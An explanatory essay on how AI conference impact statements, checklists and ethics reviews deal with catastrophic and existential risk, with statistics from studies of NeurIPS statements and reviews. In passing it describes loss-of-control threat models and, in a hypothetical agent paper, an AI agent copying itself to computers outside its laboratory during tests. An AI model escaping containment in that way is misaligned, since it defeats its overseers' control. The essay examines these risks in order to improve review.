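# Catastrophic risk in research impact statements and ethics review

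## Impact statements, ethics review and catastrophic harm

Scientists, funders and publishers have several ways of checking whether research could do harm. An impact statement is a passage or form in which authors describe the likely good and bad consequences of their research. For instance, a paper on imitating voices might describe how the technique could help people who have lost their speech and how fraudsters could use it. In an ethics review, people other than the authors assess a project or paper against ethical rules. A privacy specialist might, for example, read a paper on face recognition to check whether the people in the photographs gave consent. In computing, both tools developed around harms such as lost privacy, biased decisions and lost jobs. It is less clear whether they can also identify a project that might contribute to mass death or to people losing control of advanced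 AI.

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society, though writers draw the line in different places. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 AI experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples. A single very destructive hurricane can cause financial losses on that scale, so the financial threshold is far easier to reach than the death threshold. Existential risk, or x-risk, is narrower and covers only risks of human extinction or of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed two million people would be catastrophic by the survey's thresholds but not existential.

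### Two sources of harm and three routes to catastrophe

Research can do harm while it is under way, whether or not it is ever published. For example, a modified virus could infect a laboratory worker, or an AI agent under test could reach computers outside its test environment. Research can also do harm later, when other people use the findings. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) call these two kinds of harm "research process harms" and "downstream consequences" in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, and they warn that a remedy for one can worsen the other. In their example, better privacy protection for research subjects could make possible a study whose results help someone invade the privacy of others. Similarly, a laboratory with perfect containment can still publish a dangerous method.

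The best-known form of ethics review, the institutional review board (IRB), deals mostly with how research is conducted. Research on human subjects, such as a trial of a new sleeping pill, needs approval from one of these committees before it begins. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that IRBs look at direct effects on participants and much less at later applications. A project to train a more capable AI system, with no human participants, would ordinarily never come before an IRB.

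Published findings can lead to catastrophe by three routes, one of which is deliberate misuse. Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, software that designs medicines by steering away from toxic molecules will find toxic ones if its user reverses the goal. Sometimes the finding alone is enough for misuse. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave that name to risks that arise from the spread of true information, and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a standard example. A summary of his categories, *Types of information hazards*, also includes the "attention hazard", where pointing people to a dangerous idea raises the risk even though the idea is already known. This is a problem for impact statements, because explaining in detail how criminals might use a result gives them some help.

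The next route is accident, where a later user builds on a published method and misjudges it. For example, a power company might run its grid on control software that fails under conditions the original researchers never tested.

The remaining route is research that speeds up progress towards AI systems that people cannot control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sketches several such scenarios. In some, developers deploy a powerful system without recognising how powerful it is or that its aims diverge from theirs; in another, rival developers race and neglect safety. A paper can contribute to such an outcome without anyone misusing it. Even safety research can do so if it also advances the general abilities of AI systems, a side effect the field calls a capabilities externality. For example, a technique that makes a language model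 follow instructions more faithfully may make it easier to supervise, but it also makes the model more useful in general. Critch and Krueger selected 29 research directions for their possible value to human survival, and remarked that leaving out every direction with potential bad side effects would have produced "a very empty document".

### Where the checks fall in the life of a project

The table lists the steps of a typical project from idea to release. Real projects often take the steps out of order, and code tends to come out with the first public draft.

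| Stage | Usual check |
|---|---|
| Idea | The researchers' own judgement, or a supervisor's |
| Funding | Review of the proposal by the funder, often with a passage on expected impacts |
| Approval | IRB for human subjects; biosafety and dual-use review for some life-science work |
| Experiments | Laboratory safety rules and any conditions attached to the approval |
| Preprint | Often none, unless an employer reviews papers before they go out |
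| Peer review | Impact statement or checklist; ethics flag and ethics review |
| Publication | Final decision by editors or conference chairs, sometimes with conditions |
| Release of code, data or models | The authors' or their employer's decision; licences or managed access |

A preprint is a paper its authors post publicly before or without peer review, for example on the server arXiv. The Computing Community Consortium observed in a white paper (CCC, 2020) that sharing results without any peer review had become dramatically easier. An ethics flag is a technical reviewer's request to send a submitted paper to ethics reviewers. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers flag a paper by ticking a checkbox, and the conference does not expect them to investigate the concern themselves (FAccT, 2026). Managed access means releasing data, code or models only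 to people whom the holder has vetted for a stated purpose. For example, a laboratory might share a model with university teams that have explained what they want it for. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, from one of the largest AI conferences (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), recommends looser safeguards for models at high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct for users, to allow controlled use.

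Most of the checks specific to AI research are near the bottom of the table. Prunkl and colleagues class IRBs and funders as early checks and conference requirements as late ones, because authors have finished the project by the time they submit a paper. A late check can still change what authors publish, but it has less influence on what they do. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced papers that were flagged for ethics concerns at another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and later resubmitted after rejection or withdrawal. Of 446 resubmissions, 217 showed no observable change related to the concern and another 153 changed mainly the wording, so the methods and procedures at issue stayed the same in 83% of cases. The count leaves out projects that authors gave up because of a flag, so it may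 understate the effect of review.

Preprints weaken late checks further. NeurIPS has allowed authors to post a paper publicly while it is under review, so an ethics reviewer may assess a method that anyone could have downloaded weeks earlier. If the information itself is dangerous, rejecting the paper does nothing to withdraw that information.

### From a 2018 proposal to the 2021 checklist

The idea of using peer review for this purpose in computing owes much to a blog post from March 2018. *It's Time to Do Something* (2018, reissued in 2021) was written by twelve computer scientists for the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that their field advertised the benefits of its inventions but not the harms, as if medical researchers wrote up treatments and ignored the side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to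 require that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support their claims with citations. As a first test of what was "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues also addressed research that does more harm than good. They said authors should first describe technologies or policies that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If no such argument works, reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical, since the public has no reason to pay for research that will hurt it. But they thought conferences should still publish a paper that its authors and reviewers all agree is harmful, and that the profession should count a record of such choices against a researcher in hiring and promotion. That may work for harms that build up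 slowly and that society can correct, but it suits information hazards poorly, because publication is the dangerous step and a career penalty comes years too late.

Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) reported that several researchers attributed the timing to worry about advances in AI combined with the 2016 US election.

Two years later NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), it required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. In its guidance for authors (NeurIPS, 2020), the conference referred them to the 2018 post for motivation, let those with very theoretical work write that the section did not apply, and promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement.

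NeurIPS began ethics review in the same year, as a separate process. Papers that reviewers flagged went to a pool of ethics advisers if their technical reviews were strong. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers, and that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes. In its call for papers, the conference reserved the right to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, regardless of scientific quality. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, states that the conference could not do this in 2020, but the call for papers is the better authority on the conference's own rules.

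According to the organisers of *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a workshop at that year's NeurIPS, supporters saw impact statements as a crucial first step, while critics doubted that AI researchers were well placed to reason about effects on society without help from other disciplines.

NeurIPS required the stand-alone statement for one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who chaired the 2021 programme, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The checklist that replaced the statement covers reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as potential negative effects on society. The chairs put it in the paper template so that authors would see the questions while writing. Authors could discuss harm wherever it fitted best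 in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Answering "no" to a question was not grounds for rejection.

One drawback of the change was that a paragraph on consequences, which took no space from the technical argument in 2020, had to fit into the same nine pages as the experiments in 2021. The chairs' examples of harm were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training large models, fairness, privacy and security. An author following that list would have little reason to think about a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system.

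Ethics review continued alongside the checklist. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year and the chairs rejected one on ethical grounds. The review remains advisory. Ethics reviewers comment and make recommendations, but the main programme committee decides whether to accept or reject a paper, according to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers.

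### Why catastrophic harm is a hard case

An ethics reviewer can find out whether a dataset's subjects gave consent by reading the paper or emailing its authors. Reviewers have much less evidence for judging catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are rare and the ones that matter most here have never happened.

Laplace's law of succession shows how little can be learned from a record with no catastrophes in it. The law estimates the chance of an event on the next trial as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier trials, in none of which the event occurred. Critch and Krueger apply it to human extinction from natural causes. A hundred centuries have passed without one, so the estimate for the next century is 1/102, or about 1%, which they treat as an upper limit. For a technology used for five years without a catastrophe, the formula gives one chance in seven for the coming year. For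 any technology with no history, it gives one in two, which reflects only the lack of data.

Expert opinion can fill part of the gap. In the 2026 survey, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk under business as usual. These estimates cover whole categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and include the $100 billion losses. A reviewer needs to know a single paper's marginal risk, which is how much the paper changes the probability or size of harm. A paper that supplies a step no one had worked out could add a great deal of risk, while one that reprints a poison recipe found in any large library adds almost none.

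Hecht and colleagues answered complaints about uncertainty by arguing that authors already make uncertain claims about the good their work will do, so they can hardly refuse to discuss the bad. This is persuasive for the harms they had in mind, such as job losses from self-driving cars, which people foresaw years ahead. It is less persuasive for an unprecedented event, which may have no press coverage to prompt discussion and no earlier study to cite. Critch and Krueger claim, more modestly, that it is very difficult to forecast whether a line of research will increase the danger, but that researchers may still be able to steer it in a safer direction if they keep the danger in mind.

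The harm a paper leads to also depends on decisions made after publication. Most machine-learning papers describe general-purpose methods, and real-world effects often come from many papers together, so it is difficult to attribute an effect to any one of them, as the ethics guidelines of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) acknowledge. Suppose a new training method leads to disaster only if another laboratory scales it up, a company releases the result, someone removes the safeguards, that person intends to kill, and the attack succeeds. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is one in 100,000. If each has a 20% chance, disaster is 32 times as likely. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the expected toll rises from 10 deaths to 320, and a reviewer has no data for choosing between 10% and 20% at any of the five steps.

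## What AI conferences ask about severe harm

AI conferences ask authors to describe possible harms in words and ask reviewers to flag papers that worry them, not to choose between such numbers. This section starts with NeurIPS because several other venues adapted its documents. The adapted versions include the International Conference on Machine Learning's *Research Ethics*, TMLR's guidelines, and ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which covers papers on language technology.

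### A paper's path through NeurIPS

Authors begin with a checklist of 16 questions, and NeurIPS rejects any paper without it before review. They answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification, which the conference publishes with the final paper. Three of the questions bear on severe harm:

- **Code of ethics (question 9):** Does the research conform "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics?
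- **Broader impacts (question 10):** Does the paper discuss both the positive and the negative effects the work could have on society?
- **Safeguards (question 11):** Does the paper describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators?

In its broader impacts question, NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms from technology that works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. Software that sets drug doses, for example, might put pharmacists out of work if it works well, poison patients if it fails, or help a murderer choose a dose. Authors should point out a negative application if there is "a direct path" to it. In NeurIPS's example, the inventor of a better image generator could fairly mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, but the inventor of a generic algorithm for training neural networks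 does not need to say that it would help people build deepfake models faster.

NeurIPS (2026) reprints the Code of Ethics in a handbook for authors and reviewers. Under the safety clause, researchers should consider foreseeable ways in which their technology could "harm, injure or kill people", whether through direct use, side effects or misuse. The clause also bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the security clause, researchers whose work could open security holes or cause serious accidents should recommend or build protections. Under the clause on responsible release, anyone who exposes a vulnerability in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedure.

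These clauses are broad enough to cover a pandemic or a runaway AI system, but they impose the same duty whether the harm is one death or a million. The duty is also light. The safety clause mostly requires authors to *consider* harm, so an author who considers a grave risk and wrongly decides it is small has arguably complied.

But the NeurIPS Code also expects every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce its results. For a dangerous method, that information may be the hazard. The checklist lets authors withhold code and limit access to a model to registered users, but NeurIPS still wants other researchers to have "some path" to reproducing or verifying the results.

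Reviewers and area chairs (senior reviewers who each oversee a group of papers) can flag a paper for ethics review. The form lists eight kinds of "major concern", including "Safety and security", copyright and privacy, discrimination, and environmental impact. Reviewers can separate minor concerns from major ones, but can mark a safety concern as catastrophic only in the written comments.

Reviewers who are already sure of a problem can take it straight to the area chair without an ethics review. NeurIPS gives two examples: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In the dual-use case, reviewers can ask for a revision or recommend rejection. This gives them more power than the checklist does, since a "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection.

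At NeurIPS, each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. The conference's call for volunteers set the main review period for 6–20 July 2026, with an emergency period until 13 August. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and suggest ways to reduce them, and authors can respond. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics review.

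The programme committee still makes the decision, and in extreme cases its chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. NeurIPS can also investigate a breach of the Code after publication, revoke the paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions, share the authors' identities with sister conferences and impose sanctions at future meetings. These penalties are serious for an academic and give authors a reason to follow the rules, but a paper can add to catastrophic risk without breaking any of them.

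### ICML and speculative risks

At ICML, authors write an impact statement, which ICML does not count towards the eight-page limit on the main paper. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data. A reviewer who flags a paper then ticks the kinds of expertise that an ethics reviewer would need. The options on the ICML form are:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
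- inappropriate potential applications and impact, such as human rights concerns
- responsible research practice, such as IRB approval
- privacy and security, such as personally identifiable information
- legal compliance, such as copyright and the EU AI Act
- research integrity, such as plagiarism
- other

Research integrity cases go to the programme chairs instead of ethics review. Weapons appear as an example under inappropriate applications. ICML's only example under "Privacy and security" is a dataset containing personal information, though the category's name could also cover attacks on infrastructure. The long note on the EU AI Act lists banned systems such as social scoring and manipulative software, but none that would cause mass deaths.

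ICML also limits what authors have to discuss. If risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways" are beyond a project's reasonable scope, they "need not be addressed comprehensively".

This clause is sensible because a better method for training neural networks could end up in a cancer detector, a missile or a video game, and its inventor cannot list every use. If ICML demanded such a list, a reviewer could hold up almost any paper by imagining a bad enough application. Authors would protect themselves with stock paragraphs about misuse, and readers would learn to skip them, including the occasional one with a real warning. TMLR similarly asks authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation".

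The clause in ICML's rules lets authors leave out much of what matters for catastrophic risk. A disaster that has never happened is speculative in the ordinary sense of the word, and general-purpose methods are an obvious way for research to speed up progress towards AI systems that people cannot control. An author who works on such methods can therefore cite the rules as a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk.

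ICML also groups "unforeseeable" with "speculative", although they are different problems. Authors cannot discuss a use that nobody can foresee, but they can discuss how cheaper training will let more groups build powerful models, which is foreseeable even if the resulting harm is uncertain. Excusing only unforeseeable uses would keep much of the clause's benefit. The present wording does leave reviewers some room, since an author who need not address a risk "comprehensively" might still be expected to give it a sentence or two.

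### Four other venues

ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, have already published rules for 2027. The table compares these rules with those of ACL Rolling Review and the journal TMLR.

| Venue | Does it grade severity? | Is there a category for mass harm? | Can it refuse a paper for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
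| ICLR 2027 | No | No; the closest topic is "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" | Yes, if the work violates its Code of Ethics |
| ACL Rolling Review | No | No; the closest topic is dual use | The checklist has no rule for this |
| TMLR | No | No; the closest topics are injury to living beings and serious accidents | Yes, in rare cases |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Partly; new or substantive risks get more attention | No | Yes, at the discretion of the chairs and committee |

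ICLR's ethics statement is optional and can be up to a page long, but the conference requires a statement about the authors' use of AI tools. In its Code of Ethics, ICLR defines harm as "negative consequences" and reserves the right to refuse, at any point, work that violates the Code. It also requires researchers to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", which could apply to an AI agent that behaves dangerously in a test. ICLR initially planned to review the Code every year, but the last review is dated August 2020, before today's AI agents existed.

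ACL Rolling Review asks authors whether they discussed potential risks, and a "no" with a justification does not count against them. It rejects papers without review if authors systematically give neither the relevant sections nor a justification. According to ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, flagged papers go to ethics chairs, who pass them to ethics reviewers if necessary.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tell ethics reviewers to describe a problem in terms of the ACL code of ethics and, if they cannot, to consider whether the community agrees that it is a problem. This protects authors from one reviewer's personal objections. It also makes unfamiliar dangers hard to raise, because the community is unlikely to have agreed about a harm that few members have considered.

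TMLR separates harmful applications that are incidental to a paper from those at its core. Authors who demonstrate an image classifier by sorting people by ethnicity, for instance, should sort birds instead. If the harmful use is inseparable from the contribution, authors and reviewers should examine whether the merits outweigh the harm. That question is sensible for a dangerous biological model, but TMLR has no scale for comparing the two.

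USENIX Security comes closest to treating grave risks differently, and it has just relaxed its rules. For the 2026 meeting, USENIX required an ethics appendix of up to a page, normally with an analysis of how the work affected each group of stakeholders. Authors also had to attest that their research and their plans after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

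Another security conference, CCS, adopted the same policy for 2026 and told authors that approval from an institutional review board (IRB) was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient to show that research was ethical. This guidance is useful for catastrophic risk, which is usually outside an IRB's responsibilities.

For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission and its implications, whether or not the paper has been flagged. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for "new and/or substantive risk of harm".

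This should spare researchers with routine papers from writing a page that nobody needs. But authors must now recognise for themselves when their paper is not routine, and USENIX does not define "substantive". Authors must still include an open science appendix explaining how to get their code and data.

### Three invented papers

Three invented papers show how the NeurIPS and ICML rules work on different kinds of danger.

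The *protein paper* presents a model that designs new proteins to attach to a chosen target in the body. Its authors want to help drug developers and plan to let anyone download the model. Someone else could use it to design a toxin.

The *training paper* describes an algorithm that trains any neural network to the same accuracy at half the cost. It comes with the code but no trained model.

The *agent paper* describes software that reads the AI literature, proposes experiments, writes the code and runs it. In tests, it improves a small language model without human help. The authors release the software, which relies on a commercial language model.

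| Part of the process | Protein paper | Training paper | Agent paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, broader impacts | Authors should discuss toxins | Authors need not discuss misuse | Loss of control fits, but no example suggests it |
| NeurIPS, safeguards | Applies to the released model | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| NeurIPS, "Safety and security" flag | Fits well | Fits only on a very broad reading | Fits if the reviewer thinks of the danger |
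| ICML, impact statement | Authors should discuss toxins | The speculative-risk clause applies | Authors can claim the clause |
| ICML, flag | Inappropriate applications, or "other" | "Other" | "Other" |

The protein paper is the easiest case because its danger has a precedent. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) cited drug-discovery methods that could also design biochemical weapons, and the current Code's reading list includes an article on the subject. A NeurIPS reviewer could treat a failure to mention dual use as a clear ethical problem, and at ICML the authors could hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

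It is harder to judge how dangerous the model is. The authors might answer "N/A" to the safeguards question, claiming that the paper poses no such risk. To challenge that answer, a reviewer would need to know whether the model can design toxins and whether a user could make those toxins in a laboratory. An ethics reviewer who specialises in privacy may be no better able to judge. ICML's form has no box for biological expertise, though a reviewer who knows to ask for a biologist can tick "other" and explain why.

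The NeurIPS exemption for generic algorithms fits the training paper almost exactly. The only question that obviously bears on the paper is environmental impact, and the paper does well on it because cheaper training usually uses less energy. NeurIPS even lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a way to reduce harm.

That is reasonable for many harms, since cheaper methods let universities and poorer countries take part in research. But if a model that could help with a biological attack costs $100 million to train, an advance that halves the cost would let groups with $50 million build it too. Two more such advances would bring the cost down to $12.5 million. If the danger grows with the number of groups that can afford the model, each gain in efficiency increases the danger.

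Even so, delaying every paper on efficiency would make little sense, because such papers are common, most have legitimate uses, and a reviewer cannot tell which advance will matter. The exemption is easiest to defend for a paper like this one, but it leaves a gap because no other question on either form covers the combined effect of many such papers.

The agent paper is a different test of the forms because its gravest risk comes from the software working as intended. If such agents became very good at AI research, AI systems might improve faster than people could check them. NeurIPS tells authors to consider harm from technology that functions correctly, so a thoughtful author could discuss this risk. But its examples of harm are much the same as in 2021, and an author who worked from them might write only about fabricated results.

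The safeguards question also fits this case poorly. NeurIPS asks about data and models with a high risk of misuse, but these authors are releasing software that calls someone else's model. Loss of control also does not require misuse. At ICML, the authors could describe the danger as speculative and say little about it. A reviewer who disagreed would have to choose "other" or stretch the category on inappropriate applications.

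The agent could also cause harm during the experiments, for example by copying itself to a computer outside the laboratory. The NeurIPS clauses on harm from the research process cover the pay and protection of human participants and the handling of data, but not the containment of an AI system under test. NeurIPS also requires authors to describe any agent that forms an important part of their method, and it does not allow an agent to be an author. These rules help readers assess the science and identify who is responsible for it, but they do not make the experiment safer.

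A good reviewer could raise any of these concerns in the written comments, even if the form has no question about them. But only a reviewer who already worries about catastrophic risk is likely to notice the danger in the training paper or the agent paper. An ordinary reviewer is much more likely to notice it in the protein paper.

### When the preprint comes first

A reviewer at ICLR or USENIX, as at NeurIPS, may spot the danger too late, because the work may already be public. ICLR and USENIX both let authors post preprints during review, and USENIX also lets them give talks about their work.

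According to its call for papers, ICLR 2027 has a submission deadline of 25 September 2026, releases reviews on 5 November and announces decisions on 16 December. If an author posted the protein paper as a preprint on the day of the deadline, it would be public for almost six weeks before the authors saw a review and for nearly twelve weeks before the conference could reject it.

NeurIPS and USENIX restrict publicity during review to keep reviewers from learning who wrote a submission, rather than to prevent harm. NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising of a submission as a violation, but an author can comply and still post a dangerous method online without promoting it.

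Anonymous review also makes it harder for ethics reviewers to assess information hazards. Rejecting or redacting a paper can't do much good if the hazardous information is already public, so reviewers need to know whether it is. But NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints of the papers they are assessing, and its ethics reviews generally follow the same anonymous procedure.

Submitting a paper to ICLR makes it public, and even rejected papers stay public with their authors named. Authors who realise after the deadline that their paper is dangerous can withdraw it, but ICLR will not delete it. ICLR moves the paper to a public section for withdrawn work and immediately reveals the authors' names. NeurIPS is more cautious and makes a rejected paper public only if its authors choose.

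One advantage of open review is that anyone with an account can comment on an ICLR submission during the public discussion, so a biologist from outside the field could warn about the protein paper. But a public warning might draw attention to the most dangerous part of the work, so it would be safer to use ICLR's option to restrict a comment to reviewers and organisers.

Review can still help after a preprint is public. Authors often hold back their code or model until a conference accepts the paper, so a reviewer can ask for managed access before the release. USENIX lets authors keep code and data private because of "adversarial risk" if they explain the decision. Authors who expect an ethics review might also choose a safer design from the start.

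## What authors and ethics reviewers have written

Because the rules are so loose, much depends on what authors and reviewers choose to write. Researchers have studied this most closely for NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of its experiment. Those figures are dated because authors then had few examples to follow and had never seen today's AI agents. Two studies use data from 2026 but cover only computer security.

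### Statements from 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, and the median was 138. The shortest consisted of two words, "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

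The researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361 by hand to identify opt-outs. They classed 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs. Some of the short ones were ambiguous, so a stricter or looser reading would give anything from 7% to 11%. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers but only 2% of papers on applications. Three-quarters of the theory papers therefore had a statement of some kind, although NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it.

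Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". They call this a crude measure. The count misses benefits described in other words, such as a statement that a method could help doctors find tumours.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements from the same conference in random order and sorted passages into themes. They stopped at 300 statements because further ones added little. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and a few denied that their work could do any harm. Others added a brief caveat at the end. For example, one team working on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, described the benefits of their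 work and then remarked that any such method might have military uses.

The table gives the share of statements that touched on each theme. A statement could count under several.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Use of a method on a wider range of problems | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
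| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Authors mostly presented efficiency and wider access as benefits, although both can make dangerous systems available to more people. One exception was a paper on image generation, whose authors said that easier tools would also help people make harmful deepfakes.

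Only 31 of the 300 statements (10%) mentioned when effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Authors more often said who might be affected (64% of statements). In 24%, they indicated who should deal with the harm, such as companies, policymakers, other researchers or the practitioners who would use the method. In another 7%, they recommended action without saying who should take it.

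Nanayakkara and colleagues recorded whether authors were positive or negative, specific or vague, and certain or uncertain, but not how severe the harms were. In their figures, warnings about a biased film recommender and a biased parole system would both count as bias.

### After the change to a checklist

In 2021, when NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist, far fewer authors discussed the effects of their work on society. Those discussions could now be anywhere in a paper, so for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues used software to search for phrases such as "societal impact". They found them in 768 papers, or 33% of those accepted.

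The software could have missed authors who used other words, so the researchers read 12 of the remaining 1,566 papers and found no discussion of societal impact. Twelve is a small sample. If a fifth of the 1,566 papers had discussed societal impact, there would still be about a 7% chance of picking 12 that didn't. But even then, fewer than half of all accepted papers would have discussed it, compared with 90% the year before.

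The researchers then coded a random sample of 231 statements:

- 36% discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms.
- 18% warned against using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose.
- 14% mentioned malicious users.
- 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2% the authors had already done something about it.

One of the few teams that had acted wrote a paper on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They pointed out that training a transformer uses a lot of energy and offered an approximation that needs far less computation.

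More often, authors left the problem to someone else. Some told practitioners to take care without explaining how, and others left the matter to future research. Authors also commonly argued that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones. In a 2020 statement quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the authors wrote that they had only improved an existing capability, so they were unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. Such claims about marginal risk may well be true of a small improvement, but authors can make the same claims about each small improvement that follows.

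### What ethics reviewers did

Thirteen papers reached the NeurIPS ethics advisers in 2020. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that they revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues, who took these results from the programme chairs' account, do not give the outcome for the other two papers or say whether the conference rejected the four papers on ethical grounds alone.

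The 13 papers flagged in 2020 were roughly one in 700 submissions, while the 265 flagged in 2021 were about one in 34. The 2020 figure leaves out papers with weaker technical reviews, so the difference doesn't show that ethical concerns became 20 times as common. The increase in flags also didn't lead to more rejections, since only one paper was rejected on ethical grounds in 2021.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. NeurIPS kept the reviews of another 215 flagged papers private because it had rejected the papers and their authors had not chosen to publish the reviews. The study therefore omits more than four-fifths of the flagged papers, which would include any that NeurIPS rejected as too dangerous.

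Ethics reviewers discussed substantive questions, such as racial discrimination, surveillance and the use of controversial datasets, in 70% of the public reviews. They raised policy issues, such as missing details of IRB approval, in 22%. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 51% of reviews and to reduce the harm in 27%.

Ethics reviewers also recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in only six, one of which concerned an example of an attack. More explanation usually helps readers who want to know a method's limits, but asking for it could be a mistake when the paper contains an information hazard.

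Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were open to at least some of the advice each time. But NeurIPS did not check whether authors had followed the advice unless it had made acceptance conditional on the changes.

### How often authors mention catastrophe

None of these studies counts how often authors mention catastrophic or existential risk, but their results allow a rough guess.

Ashurst and colleagues list the 30 most frequent words related to effects on society. "Privacy" appears 403 times across the 1,898 statements and "safety" 202 times. No word on the list refers specifically to weapons, pandemics or extinction. However, a word needed about 200 uses to make the list, so "extinction" could have appeared in 100 statements and still been left off. "Safety" is also ambiguous, since an author may mean the safety of a self-driving car.

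The 2021 sample gives a tighter limit on how many papers discussed catastrophic misuse. Only 14% of statements mentioned malicious users, and only a third of accepted papers had a statement. If the sample is typical, about 5% of accepted papers discussed malicious use of any kind, and no more than that discussed catastrophic misuse. The usual examples were deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though Liu and colleagues also found authors who said their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. They remark that authors repeated a small set of harms that differed widely in severity.

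This limit does not cover accidents or loss of control. In one 2021 paper, researchers discussed the danger of an AI system whose aims differ from people's, and suggested using data on human preferences to correct trained agents before deployment. So a few authors raised grave dangers without being asked, but most wrote about problems their field already discussed. If authors did the same today, few would write about catastrophe, although the subject is much better known than in 2021.

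### Papers on AI agents that hack

Research on hacking agents is a useful test case because its misuse is easy to foresee. In a penetration test, a security specialist attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Researchers have built AI agents that do this on their own, and a criminal could use the same agents to attack a hospital. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers on such agents from 2023 to 2026. The figures here come from a revision based on searches in June 2026. One author coded the papers, two language models coded them again, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

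| What authors reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protection for the laboratory and its immediate targets | 91% |
| The risk of dual use | 57% |
| Both good and bad consequences | 44% |
| Any countermeasure, including general security advice | 33% |
| A concrete countermeasure | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms against benefits | 7% |
| A greater risk of abuse as language models improve | 4% |

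In 43% of papers about software that breaks into computers, the authors did not mention that someone might abuse it. They were much better at preventing accidents during their own experiments, for example by running the software in an isolated network. That protects the laboratory but does not prevent abuse by someone who downloads the software later.

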